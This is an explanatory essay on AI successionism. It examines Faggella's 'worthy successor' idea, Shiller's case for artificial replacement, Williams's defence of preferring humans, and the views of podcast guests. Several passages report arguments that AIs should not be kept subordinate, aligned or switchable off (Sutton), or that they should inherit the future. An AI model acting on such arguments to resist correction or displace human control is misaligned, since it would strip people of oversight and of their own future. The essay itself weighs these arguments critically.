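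"Beyond" can also mean "different". In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, David Roden (2011) describes the posthuman as a descendant of present humans that has stopped being human because of a history of technical alteration. He deliberately uses the value-neutral word "alteration" rather than a word like "enhancement". He also raises the possibility that human and posthuman values are incommensurable, meaning there is no common scale on which to compare them. If so, a posthuman's life might be full of things that matter enormously to it, but it would be neither true nor false that its goods were higher than human ones.

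Humans neither descended from horseshoe crabs nor replaced them. Animals much like today's horseshoe crabs were living in the sea more than 400 million years ago, and four species still exist. Everything that people value arose while the crabs were still living, so the comparison gives no reason to think that higher goods require the older species to disappear.

The example of the horseshoe crab is less comforting about what happens to a species that others overtake. Drug companies catch horseshoe crabs for their blood, which they use to test injections for bacterial contamination, and fishermen cut the crabs up for bait. The crabs' survival now depends partly on human decisions they know nothing about. A critic of Faggella can cite the crabs to show that old and new species can share a world, but would have to admit that the crabs don't do so on their own terms.

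### Could artificial minds reach further?

The third premise requires that artificial minds can have experiences, that those experiences can go beyond human ones, and that the minds can carry experience to places humans cannot reach. The last requirement is the easiest to believe, because a machine does not need air and can switch itself off for a journey of ten thousand years.

Some of Faggella's own guests deny the first, at least for the computers that exist now. Pearce calls "digital mind" an oxymoron because he thinks digital computers, unlike animal nervous systems, are incapable of *phenomenal binding*. This is how the brain combines many separate pieces of processing into a single experience, so that a person sees one red ball rolling past and not a color, a shape and a movement. If he is right, today's kind of AI cannot carry the flame of consciousness. The complexity theorist Stuart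 Kauffman's objection would rule out carrying the flame of life. He told Faggella that living things build themselves out of real matter, whereas computers only move symbols around, so more sophisticated computing will never make an AI alive.

Both positions are controversial, and neither rules out every artificial mind. Kauffman thinks that robots able to build themselves deserve caution. But anyone who gave the future to digital minds based on this premise would be risking everything on an unsettled question. If the premise were false, the loss would be hard to detect, since an unconscious machine trained on human writing might talk about an inner life as movingly as a conscious one.

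A successor that spreads could also lose the qualities that made it worthy. The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry argues that the real danger of advanced AI is evolvability, not superintelligence or consciousness. Once systems copy themselves with variations, and some variants spread more than others, natural selection begins. Selection would favor rich experience only if it helped the machines spread, so a lineage that left Earth full of joy could have lost it by the time it reached the next star. Faggella wants a successor that can keep changing, which is much the same ability that worries Szathmáry.

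The premise also doesn't show that artificial minds are the only way to reach new goods. Connor Glass, whose company builds implants that connect to the nerves, agrees that biological evolution has reached its limit. But he told Faggella that humanity's next stage is the cyborg, not the pure robot, and he still describes himself as on "team human". If altered people can reach higher goods too, the existence of such goods is no argument for making a successor of another kind.

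### Must people promote value wherever it occurs?

The duty to promote value is the first part of the argument that obliges people to act. Faggella told his New York audience that they could tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". His appeal draws on an admirable history of people learning, over several centuries, to care about those outside their own sex, race and nation. Many now care about animals too, so it seems natural to extend that care to minds made of silicon.

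But each of these earlier steps extended moral concern to another group without replacing an existing one. The abolition of slavery did not require former slaveholders to disappear and make room for more deserving people. Someone can believe that a conscious AI's pain matters as much as a person's without believing that anyone has a duty to create it. The philosopher Jan Narveson made a similar distinction about children, writing that he was in favor of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". Someone who agrees with him may admire the possible joys of posthuman minds and feel no obligation to bring them about. Many philosophers think this neutrality leads to paradoxes, and utilitarians who want as much total happiness as possible reject it. Faggella's argument depends on something like the utilitarians' view, but he has not shown that everyone should hold it.

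The journalist Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, describes people who think that humanity should accept being wiped out if a more valuable species can take its place, and asks, "more valuable to whom?" She writes that value does not come from some cosmic vantage point, because "it's always value to someone". Her objection is strongest against the idea that things can be valuable independently of anyone. It works less well against a defender who says that the successor's joys would be valuable to the successor. That defender can agree that all value is value to someone and still think that there should be more beings to whom things are valuable. Samuel's point does show that people would be giving up things that are valuable to them for the sake of beings that do not exist yet and would not miss anything if nobody ever made them.

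Samuel also describes the successionists' argument that AIs could become humanity's moral superiors, and that it is therefore wrong to keep them subordinate or even to align them with human values. This argument assumes that there is a single scale of moral worth, that people could recognize a being higher on it, and that the higher being should get its way. The last assumption would be strange in ordinary life. If a woman's neighbor is kinder and wiser than she is, she may have good reason to ask his advice, but that does not give him a right to her house.

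Someone can oppose replacing humanity and still want it to change a great deal. Some humanists look for fixed traits that make humans unique and find value only in people as they now exist, a view the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "the naive version of humanism". Samuel agrees that it is inadequate, since human beings have always been changing. Farming, for example, reshaped their jaws. Whether people are entitled to favor their own kind *because* it is their own is a separate dispute.

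Another weakness is the step from "is" to "ought". In the eighteenth century David Hume observed that writers on morality move from how things are to how they should be without explaining why one follows from the other. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, takes this step openly. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, and concludes that people should help that drive along. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But the universe also tends to spread its heat evenly until nothing more can happen, and nobody thinks people have a duty to speed up that process.

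Faggella's version is more careful because he argues both that powers have grown and that their growth made love and creativity possible. Anyone who values love and creativity, and thinks people should bring about new goods of that kind, can reasonably conclude that powers should keep growing. But this conclusion depends on a duty to promote value, which is a separate moral belief that no fact about evolution can establish.

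### The plastic forest

Critics of successionism tell a parable about a man walking in a forest when a stranger offers to build him a better one. This "forestier" forest would be made of plastic plants and drones, with more greenness and more birds. The man says he likes real plants, and the stranger asks what he likes about them. He says that they grow, vary, smell good, clean the air, house insects, and rustle in the wind. The stranger promises plastic plants that do all of this to a greater degree, and accuses him of a backward attachment that will rob future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

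Most people feel that something has gone wrong by this point. The man tried to list what he loved, but his list was incomplete, and whatever he forgot to mention is missing from the new forest. The same could happen with love or meaning. If someone described what was good about them and an AI maximized every property in the description, the result might fit the description but contain nothing that the person wanted.

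The critics go on to claim that every definition of value breaks when someone tries to maximize it. People in the technology industry sometimes say that complexity is what matters, since brains and societies are so complex. The standard mathematical definition is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object:

K(x) = the length of the shortest program p such that a fixed computer, running p, outputs x.

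A million zeros have a very low K, because a short program can print them. The text of *Hamlet* has a higher K, but English is full of patterns, so a program can still be much shorter than the play. A random string of the same length has almost no patterns, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain nearly all of it. By this measure, the random string is worth more than *Hamlet*. If value is measured by entropy, or disorder, the best possible universe is a thin cloud of gas. Using negentropy, the opposite of entropy, makes the best universe a motionless one at absolute zero.

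The critics think that "intelligence" escapes their objection only because nobody can define it mathematically, but the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007. Their definition scores an agent by how much reward it can get across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. This still doesn't make intelligence a good measure of value. The agent with the highest score is the one best at pursuing reward, whatever the reward is for, and the formula doesn't measure whether the agent feels anything.

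These examples make a strong case against building a future around any single quantity. They do not prove that every definition fails, and a hedonist like Pearce could deny that a universe of bliss is a failure. They count equally against projects that put humans first, such as an AI that only maximized human contentment. The mistake in each case is to maximize a crude description, which people can do whether or not they build a successor.

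Some readers of the parable replied that a better forest does not have to be plastic. People have already changed the forests Americans walk in today. Loggers have cut down about 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, and an imported fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut in the East. If it was possible to make forests so much worse, it must be possible to make them better. One reader imagined trees as tall as redwoods, with worms and slugs living in soil that had collected on branches 200 feet above the ground. Some of the trees would bear peaches or walnuts. Fireflies and glowing mushrooms would light the paths at night, there would be no ticks or mosquitoes, and the wolves and bears would never attack anyone. The reader would be delighted to have such a forest somewhere, but not everywhere, because variety has value too.

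This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that improving a thing always ruins it, but the superforest is better *for people*. The trees grow natural handholds so that visitors can climb them, the fruit suits human tastes, and the bears are tame for the visitors' sake. A successor that improved the world in this way would serve human purposes, but Faggella expects his successor's values to go far beyond human ones. A closer parallel would be a forest that was wonderful by standards no visitor could understand, and that might have no room for visitors.

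The same reader offered a stronger example. Fifty years from now, someone might have known a particular AI for a long time, found it compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and decided to leave it as their descendant instead of having children. That person would be relying on ordinary feelings about heirs, not on a formula. The example shows that preferring an artificial heir can be sane, but not that one person, or many people, could make that choice for everyone else.

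Another reader defended *potentia* directly, as the growing complexity of life in a form that respects the individuality of human beings, rather than one more quantity to maximize. On this reading, it is close to research on "open-endedness", the study of systems that keep producing new things without settling on a final state. The worthy successor series would then be about what kind of *process* should shape the future, with democracy and decentralization among the possible answers, and without the assumption that AIs must take humanity's place.

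Kauffman's work gives this reading some support. He argues that evolution produces new possibilities that nobody can list or deduce in advance. If he is right, nobody can add up all the powers that life might develop, so there is no total to maximize. But then nobody can tell which of two futures contains more potentia either, and the idea gives little help to someone deciding whether to hand over the world to AI.

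The reader offered this only as a personal interpretation, and it is kinder than what Faggella has said. He told Docker that he was not optimistic about humans having a good place after something vastly beyond them arrives. Nothing in "the powers a being uses to persist" requires that being to respect individuals. Adding that requirement makes the view much more attractive, but then the respect protects people and the potentia contributes very little.

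### From better minds to minds in charge

If all four premises are true, people have reason to create valuable new minds and help them spread. They could do this while remaining in charge, perhaps by using obedient AI to work out how to make conscious minds that flourish, and by giving those minds whole solar systems to live in. An AI that always remained a tool could help fill the galaxy with posthuman joy. Faggella's conclusion requires the further premise that there will be much less of this joy, or none, unless an AI decides the future.

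Humans might be too timid or too selfish to make room for minds that surpass them, or might never understand the new goods well enough to pursue them. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, suggested wisdom to Faggella as a different standard. He defines wisdom as grasping facts about what ought to be, just as knowledge is grasping facts about what is. He holds that spreading intelligence and power across the cosmos matters only insofar as it also spreads wisdom. A mind wiser than people in this sense would have a much better claim to make decisions than one that merely had better experiences.

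Faggella also regards lasting human control as a fantasy, which he mocks as the "eternal hominid kingdom", and Sutton calls succession inevitable. If humans will lose control whatever they do, they have good reason to prefer a good successor to a bad one, whether or not they believe in higher goods or a duty to the cosmos. Even someone who would have liked humans to rule forever could agree. This may be the most persuasive case for working on worthy successors, but it makes the successor a second-best option, as it was for Christiano, rather than the purpose of building AGI.

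The premise that all value comes from experience is the easiest to give up. Someone who thought that agency, beauty or wisdom mattered more could make the same argument for a successor that excelled in one of those. Someone who cared enough about survival could also drop the claim about higher goods, but the argument would then justify a guardian for human life rather than a mind with new values. The argument does need the claim that artificial minds could have valuable lives, or whatever else one counts as valuable. It depends most, though, on the duty to promote value wherever it occurs and on the unstated claim that an AI must be in charge for that to happen. Someone who rejects the duty can marvel at what posthuman minds might feel and still decline to build them. It is also possible to accept the duty but doubt the claim about control, and so build these minds while keeping humans in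 charge.

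## Whether people may prefer their own kind

People who decline to build posthuman minds, however splendid, may do so simply because they are on the side of human beings. Successionists call this *speciesism*, which means treating a being as less important merely because it belongs to another species. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 to attack experiments on animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by comparing the attitude to racism and sexism. Larry Page used the word against Elon Musk, who by his own account replied that he was pro-human.

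Some people argue against preferring humans by supposing that a successor has everything that makes a human life matter. It feels, loves, remembers and makes plans at least as well as people do. The only reason left to prefer humans is then their species, and a preference based on species alone is a prejudice. They conclude that people have no good reason to want the future to be human.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that there could be AIs that differ from humans in no morally relevant respect, and that such AIs would deserve similar moral consideration. But giving AIs that consideration does not require letting them inherit the future. A man can believe that his neighbor's children have the same rights as his own and still leave his savings to his own. This is *partiality*, giving extra moral weight to one's own family, group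 or species because it is one's own. The charge of speciesism is plainly justified against someone who would torture a conscious AI because it is made of silicon, but much less clearly justified against someone who wants their own kind to continue.

### Important to us

The British philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge of speciesism in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after his death. He argued that to favor humans, people need only believe that human beings "are more important to us", which is hardly surprising, since the people discussing the question are human. Critics of speciesism often suppose that anyone who favors humans must also think humans are important in the scheme of things. Most people in the Renaissance did think so, and even Martin Luther, who considered humanity wretchedly fallen, took the fall to be a central concern of God's. Williams thought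 the universe had no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it, and feeling insignificant in it is as confused as feeling important.

A critic can grant this and still ask why being human is a reason to save a woman when being white is no reason to give a man a job. Williams replied that the two reasons have worked differently in practice. Racists who had to justify themselves rarely cited skin color alone. They made false claims about intelligence or character that served to keep them in power. "It's a human being" seems to need no such support; a rescuer who hears that there are people in a burning building, for example, does not ask how clever they are.

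Singer would replace species with traits such as self-awareness and rationality, which he thinks make a being a *person*. Williams asked why these traits should count when being human does not. If they count because people value them, then being human should count too, because people also value that. If they count because the world is better for containing them, then the argument again relies on a cosmic scale of importance. The same question applies to Faggella's two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis, and to his appeal to "the cosmic questions".

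*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes on the lecture, gives a good reply to this: someone can judge suffering to be bad from a human point of view without pretending to speak for the universe. "Because it hurts" also explains why an act is wrong in a way that "because she's human" does not. Williams has shown that both judgments come from people, but not that they are equally good. The notes also raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable, since loyalty to one's race is a loyalty too. Williams admitted that lies and violence often accompany such feelings. One way to tell acceptable loyalties from unacceptable ones is by what they take from others. White supremacists denied living people what was owed to them. A couple who would rather have a child than build a machine take nothing from the machine, because it does not exist.

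The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species is an arbitrary line, based on who can interbreed or on chromosome structure. He imagines people discovering that half the people on Earth are made of silicon instead of carbon. Presumably nobody would mind much, so biology cannot be what people care about. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by distinguishing the biological idea of a species from the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics and depends on how people respond to one another. The silicon people would still count as human in the everyday sense.

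This saves Williams's view, but it has an implication that opponents of AI successors may not want to accept. If the silicon neighbors are human because they have shared human life all along, an AI that grew up in a family, went to school and buried its friends might one day count as human too. Grau also holds only that being human can matter morally. He does not say how much, and he allows that a nonhuman could have equal or higher moral standing.

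### When the other side can argue

Williams thought people could treat loyalty to their species as obvious because no other animal can challenge it. A cow cannot ask for a justification, so the only question about cows is how people should treat them. He imagined visitors from space who could argue, follow rules and have their own view of humanity. Anyone who thought the only question was how to treat *them* would have "seriously underestimated the problem". A conscious AI that could argue would raise the same problem, although people would have created it.

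The visitors Williams imagines are kind and reasonable, and they have run peaceful societies for longer than humans have. They have found that too much loyalty to one's species causes trouble, and they offer to remove human prejudices painlessly, along with as many local customs as necessary. Some humans would collaborate on principle. Others would resist in the name of defending humanity. Williams argued that the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea people already have, loyalty to their species. He thought people seldom mention this loyalty only because no other creature on Earth could feel the same toward its own species.

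Williams then considered a harder case, in which these wise visitors conclude that human prejudices are incurable and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Collaborators might feel reluctant, but by their own standards they could not rule out that their reluctance was just another prejudice. Williams thought the only question left then was "Which side are you on?"

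Singer replies, in a line Grau quotes, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject what he called the tribal instinct and accept humanity's removal. Savulescu allows people to resist out of self-interest, which he thinks can give a person good reason to desert a moral duty. As Grau objects, that changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be *right*.

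Singer's answer is brave and consistent, and it shows how much a strict impartialist must be willing to give up. It also assumes that people can work out what is right without relying on their attachments as humans, which Williams denied. Grau doubts that argument will ever reconcile the two sides. For a debate about real AIs, the example is also unusually favorable to the newcomers, because Williams stipulated that the visitors were benevolent and farsighted, which humans who met them would have to find out for themselves.

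### The chimps and the llamas

Williams defended loyalty to humanity in general, whereas the AI researcher Nina Panickssery argues by analogy with the family. She concedes that a definition of moral value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify, but her opposition to successionism does not depend on one. She feels about her species much as she does about her family. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she would not agree to have them sterilized or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

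Panickssery thinks that people share an interest in being free to prefer their own, not that others ought to prefer her family. This makes her view quite unlike ordinary racism, which claims that one group is superior and that everybody should recognize it. She can admit that a successor would be better than humanity by some impartial measure and still not want it to take over, just as a mother can admit that the boy next door is nicer than her son and still prefer her son.

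She also does not want humanity to stay as it is. She accepts very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, and she compares this to the evolution of humans from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor shared with chimps). She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. Both stories start with chimps and have equally admirable results, but the chimps' descendants inherit the world only in the evolutionary one.

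The example is less decisive than it looks, because several things go wrong for the chimps at once. Sterilizing someone without consent is an assault, however gently the llamas do it. If the chimps instead became so fond of the llamas that they stopped having young, the outcome would be much less horrifying. Some regret at the end of their line would remain, and people differ in how strongly they feel that. The llamas also have a grievance, since the chimps were eating them. Similarly, people who build conscious minds to use as tools would have little right to complain if those minds were ungrateful.

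Panickssery's other examples suggest that DNA is not her main concern. She is unsure whether she would object to editing herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, and thinks she might accept it if she could reflect seriously on each step. She might also accept a faithful computer simulation in which uploaded copies of her family lived and evolved at enormous speed. But everyone in the chain would have to live a full life, because she values her children whether or not they ever produce grandchildren. This challenges Faggella's picture of humanity as a point on a line, since on her view people do not exist for the sake of what comes after them.

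One of her readers replied that he too was born with a preference, to hurt people who vigorously oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. He is right that being born with a preference does not justify it. Love of one's own kind also needs people's approval on reflection. Most people do approve of family love on reflection, partly because they can usually act on it without hurting anyone. The reader's deeper worry was that favoring humans would hurt conscious AIs if it left no room for them.

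### Are distant descendants any closer?

Another critic of the case for humanity felt no more attachment to a human civilization 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of posthuman AIs, because he expected that neither would share his values. Anyone who calls the first "us" and the second "them" assumes what they need to show. Someone asked him whether he would therefore toss a coin to decide between having a baby and having a robot. He answered that he did not plan to have children and did not believe existing robots were conscious.

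The critic may be right about how different our remote descendants will be. If people freely redesign their bodies and minds, their descendants might find a present-day human as odd as a present-day human would find an AI. But few people love their descendants in the year 12,000 directly. They love their children, expect their children to love the next generation, and hope that this will go on. Such a chain can last thousands of years without anyone having to care about the far end of it. If an AI replaced humanity soon, it would break the chain while people in it were still alive, and their loss would be no smaller because their remote descendants might have been very different from them.

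The chain of descent doesn't exclude machines, however. If many families slowly and freely chose artificial heirs, their partiality toward their own heirs would bring AIs into it. The preference for one's own kind is therefore a good reason to refuse replacement now, but it doesn't permanently settle who counts as one's own kind.

### The right to defend one's own future

The critic who told the parable of the plastic forest goes further than Panickssery and recommends "a certain territoriality". People may have goals without proving that they are objectively good, and may go on living and holding power even if somebody has "proved" that another arrangement is "more optimal". This is obviously true in most of life. A family in a modest house, for example, does not have to show that nobody else would make better use of the land.

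One reader pointed out that AI developers could say the same: they want to build powerful AI, so they need not listen to an argument that it would be bad for humanity. An AI could be territorial too, and claim every galaxy it could reach. If everyone may pursue their own wishes without justification, the strongest party, which may well be the AI, gets what it wants.

The reply is a good objection to a license to do whatever one likes, but not to a right to keep what one has. The family in the modest house may lock the door, but they may not move into the house across the street or burn rubbish that poisons their neighbors. This rule is impartial because it lets everyone favor their own within the same limits. AI developers could not use it to excuse a project that put everyone else's future at risk.

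The same reader noted, though, that the rule would not stop AIs from gradually replacing humanity without violating anyone's property rights. If people sold their territory to AIs at a fair price, the right to defend it would be of little help to them.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Everything so far supports the claim that it is permissible for people to prefer their own kind. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Shiller argues that it would be morally better not to. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty. These are large assumptions, and he acknowledges that the one about consciousness is controversial.

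His argument begins with a duty that most people accept. It seems wrong for people today to enrich themselves slightly by causing severe global warming, even though most of the people who suffered would owe their existence to the pollution, because a different energy policy would have changed who met whom and which children were born. Hence people should not gain a little by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if their choice affects who those generations are.

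Shiller then argues that people have a duty to benefit the future if and only if they have this duty not to harm it. When a choice changes who will exist, it does not make any particular future person better or worse off. "Do not lower future well-being" can then only mean "do not choose the future with less of it", which is very close to "choose the future with more". So people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice. Because the earth's land, energy and raw material are limited, Shiller concludes that the next generation should be artificial if artificial creatures could turn these resources into much better lives than humans can.

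Shiller claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but he leaves open whether people would be doing wrong if they refused. He rules out forcing the change on people, would not bar them from having children, and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. He suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and that the last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company.

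The distinction between making people happy and making happy people answers Shiller's argument less easily than it answers the claim that we have a duty to fill the galaxy. Some future generation will exist either way, and Shiller asks which one it should be. Someone who says the choice makes no moral difference, because it harms nobody, has to explain what is wrong with the global warming in his example.

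A better objection is that the cost may not be small. Shiller treats the cost to the last humans as small because they could live in comfort. But many people want grandchildren, and many work on things they hope later people will enjoy. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do would seem pointless to them if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. Shiller could answer that artificial children would carry on the work and that the remaining attachment is a bias, like biases in favor of one's own sex or race, and he says something close to this. But his principle applies only if the cost is small, and the cost is small only if people's attachment to humanity counts for little. The argument therefore relies on the charge of speciesism and cannot also establish it.

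Shiller supports his argument with Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Even people who accept this principle rarely think that a couple should use a stranger's embryo whenever it has better prospects than their own. They apply the principle only among the couple's own possible children, having already allowed the couple to prefer those to a stranger's. Shiller thinks it irrelevant that artificial offspring "do not emerge directly from our genitals", and adoptive parents would agree with him, but they chose to adopt.

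Three objections that Shiller considers himself are easier for him to answer:

- *Imperfection makes life deeper.* If so, designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of it, including neurotic insecurity and failed romances. It would be an odd coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount, and nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more.
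- *Technology could perfect humans instead.* Shiller expects it to be easier to design new beings than to repair old ones, and even perfected humans would still need food and space.
- *Humans add to the world's diversity.* Artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans are, and if the species itself is valuable, a token number of people in small communities would be enough to preserve it.

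Hardly anyone who hoped for a human future would be satisfied to learn that a token population of a few thousand people would live on in a reserve. Most people want their own families and peoples to go on living, with some say in what happens to them. Shiller has a good answer to someone who only wants the species to survive the way pandas do.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) separates the process of *going* extinct from the state of *being* extinct. On an "equivalence view", which Torres holds, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is, for example because it involves suffering and early death. A peaceful and truly voluntary end to humanity would then not be bad, but neither would carrying on. On a "further-loss view", being extinct is bad in itself because of what the world would lack, such as moral agents or a finished science.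 These losses would give people a strong reason to prevent an asteroid strike, but a much weaker one to refuse Shiller's successors, who could act morally and finish the science. To refuse a successor that has everything else of value, people have to care about humans in particular, a preference Williams defends.

Another objection is that artificial successors might not be conscious. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a separate proposal to keep artificial successors ready in case a catastrophe kills everyone, discusses the prospect of extra years of life spent like a sleepwalker, playing the piano superbly but aware of nothing. Few people would accept those years, and a world of unconscious successors seems little better. Shiller finds it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could know whether artificial minds were conscious. But he warns that this doubt doesn't answer the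 moral question, so a person who relied on it entirely would have no objection left if the science improved. He also accepts that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

### Ranking people by ability

Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 2025, argues for succession on the basis of ability. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a press essay in which he asks why AI should not become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. He compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn a child off for doing wrong. When the essayist raised the possibility that AIs might wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

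Sigal Samuel of Vox asked Sutton whether a less intelligent group should accept being displaced. Eugenicists applied that idea to human beings in the first half of the twentieth century, when they tried to improve humanity by deciding who was fit to have children. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Officials called Carrie Buck feebleminded, and the Supreme Court approved her sterilization in 1927, although she had been an ordinary pupil at school.

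Eugenics would have been wrong even if its claims about intelligence had been correct. If the tests had been accurate and Buck had been the least intelligent woman in Virginia, the state would still have had no right to sterilize her. It is therefore not enough for a defender of succession to reply, truly, that the eugenicists had their facts wrong while a superintelligent AI really would be more intelligent than people. Thomas Jefferson, though he owned slaves, wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people or their property. Singer quoted that remark in his case against speciesism, arguing that if greater intelligence does not entitle one human to exploit another, it cannot entitle humans to exploit animals. By the same reasoning, it cannot entitle AIs to push humans aside. This argument against speciesism conflicts with the claim that the smarter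 should inherit the earth, although attacks on speciesism are often made together with that claim.

Some philosophers rank beings this way. Grau quotes Savulescu as accepting that, on a version of his view in which moral status rises by degrees, smarter people have more of a right to live. The alternative is a threshold above which all beings have full moral status. Robert Nozick suggested that anyone who claims a right to eat less intelligent animals must grant the same right to aliens who are as far above humans as humans are above those animals. Williams noted that a meat-eater could reply that an animal's treatment should depend on how much it understands, not on how far it falls below humans. If the threshold is the ability to understand one's life and make plans, the arrival of a smarter being does not lower anyone else's status.

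The eugenics objection has less force against Shiller, who ranks lives by how well they go and rejects coercion, but a milder form of it still applies. International surveys regularly place the Finns among the happiest people, and nobody concludes that other nations should have fewer children to free up resources for Finns. Shiller would say that unhappy nations can become happier, and that the gap between humans and his artificial creatures would be far greater than the gap between nations. A greater gap would mean a greater gain, but it does not explain why the less happy group should be the one to give way.

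### Many kinds of minds

In Vox, Samuel proposes her own alternative, a humanism that includes other minds. Many kinds of beings could live side by side, and people would have no duty to create new ones. This avoids the worst of both positions, because a conscious AI would matter if it existed, but nobody would wrong it by never building it. Her view also doesn't require ranking these beings, since they can live together without agreeing on which kind is best.

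The difficulty comes when neighbors want the same thing. Suppose a town of 50,000 people shares its only power plant with 50,000 conscious AIs, and a drought cuts the plant's output by half. If the AIs can be switched off for a year and restarted without losing anything, while people on ventilators would die within minutes, the town should get the electricity, even on an impartial view. If switching the AIs off would erase them, the choice is much harder. Someone who believes the two groups have equal moral status might have to divide the power evenly or draw lots. A partialist would save the humans, and very probably so would almost everyone in the town. The AIs might favor one another for the same reason.

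Schwitzgebel and Garza think people would probably owe more to AIs they had created than to human strangers, which makes the town's position harder to defend. If the townspeople built these AIs and made them dependent on the plant, they cannot treat the AIs as refugees who happened to arrive. Partiality can even favor the AIs, because few relations are closer than the one between a maker and a mind it has made. The absence of a duty to create AIs is most useful here, because a town that had foreseen the drought could have declined to build them.

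Suppose the AIs copy themselves overnight until there are five million of them. If electricity is divided equally per head, the humans' share falls from half to about one percent. If it goes to whoever gets the most happiness from each kilowatt-hour, the humans may get none. A world with many minds therefore needs a rule that nobody can gain a larger claim on shared resources by making more of themselves. Such a rule would be awkward for humans too, since they also multiply, but more slowly, taking about twenty years to raise an adult. The fairest version might give each community a fixed share and let it decide how many members to support.

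Separation would avoid some of these disputes. Williams thought that humans and his aliens might be too different to live together, and that a pact not to attack each other might be the best they could do. One of Panickssery's readers suggested a similar bargain in which people who want ordinary human lives would get everything within a billion light-years, and those with grander plans would get the rest of the reachable universe. Another reader objected that distance does not settle every dispute. Someone who cannot bear the thought of factory farms will still object to them when they are far away, and humans might feel the same about a region where AIs tortured one another. The bargain also depends on each side being strong enough to enforce it, and Faggella expects the AIs to become vastly stronger than humans.

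## What the guests of the interview series answered

Whether people would keep a fair share of a world with much stronger minds depends on what those minds were like. Faggella has been asking scientists and philosophers about this since July 26, 2024, when he published the first Worthy Successor interview, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the dated notes in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory*, he called the sixth interview, that October, the "final installment". But he added another in March 2025, with Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and had reached the twenty-sixth by March 2026. CastFox, a podcast directory, lists four more, the last on May 22, 2026 with Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology. Faggella has since started the Stewarding the Flame series.

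Most of the interviews last between one and two and a half hours, but Bostrom's took 38 minutes and Faggella talked to the futurist John Smart for nearly four hours. CastFox estimates that a new episode of the podcast gets between 3,800 and 17,000 listeners, though it bases this on chart positions in only four countries.

A title such as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" is a very short summary of a long conversation, written by the show in words that may not be the guest's own. The positions below come from the show's titles and summaries and from the guests' books, essays and lectures, where many of them have explained their views more fully.

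| Guest | Interview | What a good successor needs | Attitude to replacing humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | July 2024 | To leave room for people | Wants humans to keep a share |
| Richard Sutton, computer scientist | August 2024 | To cooperate peacefully, with no central control | Expects succession and welcomes it |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | September 2024 | To develop human values further | Wants those values to continue |
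| Jeff Hawkins, brain researcher and entrepreneur | October 2024 | To preserve knowledge and add to it | Accepts that knowledge may outlive people |
| Joscha Bach, cognitive scientist | October 2024 | To pursue aims over very long periods | Depends on who can do this best |
| Richard Ngo, AI researcher | April 2025 | No single standard | One possibility among many |
| Martin Rees, astronomer | Mid-2025 | To be conscious | Would welcome conscious successors |
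| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google vice president | October 2025 | To grow out of cooperation with people | Expects merging, not replacement |
| Joe Carlsmith, philosopher | November 2025 | To be a wiser civilization | Wants AI as a set of tools |
| Robin Hanson, economist | November 2025 | To be able to adapt and last | Regards AIs as descendants |
| Susan Schneider, philosopher | January 2026 | Consciousness, which intelligence may not bring | Wary while this is unknown |
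| Stephen Wolfram, physicist and software entrepreneur | February 2026 | Doubts that any mind would be "the" successor | Questions the premise |

### Making way for the machines

Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, thinks humans are an early stage in a very long process, since the sun has more than half its life left. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) wrote that people disagree about how fast machines will overtake them but hardly at all about whether it will happen. In *Martin Rees*, Faggella says his guest sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build their own successors. Rees thinks wasting the chance of a much more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species.

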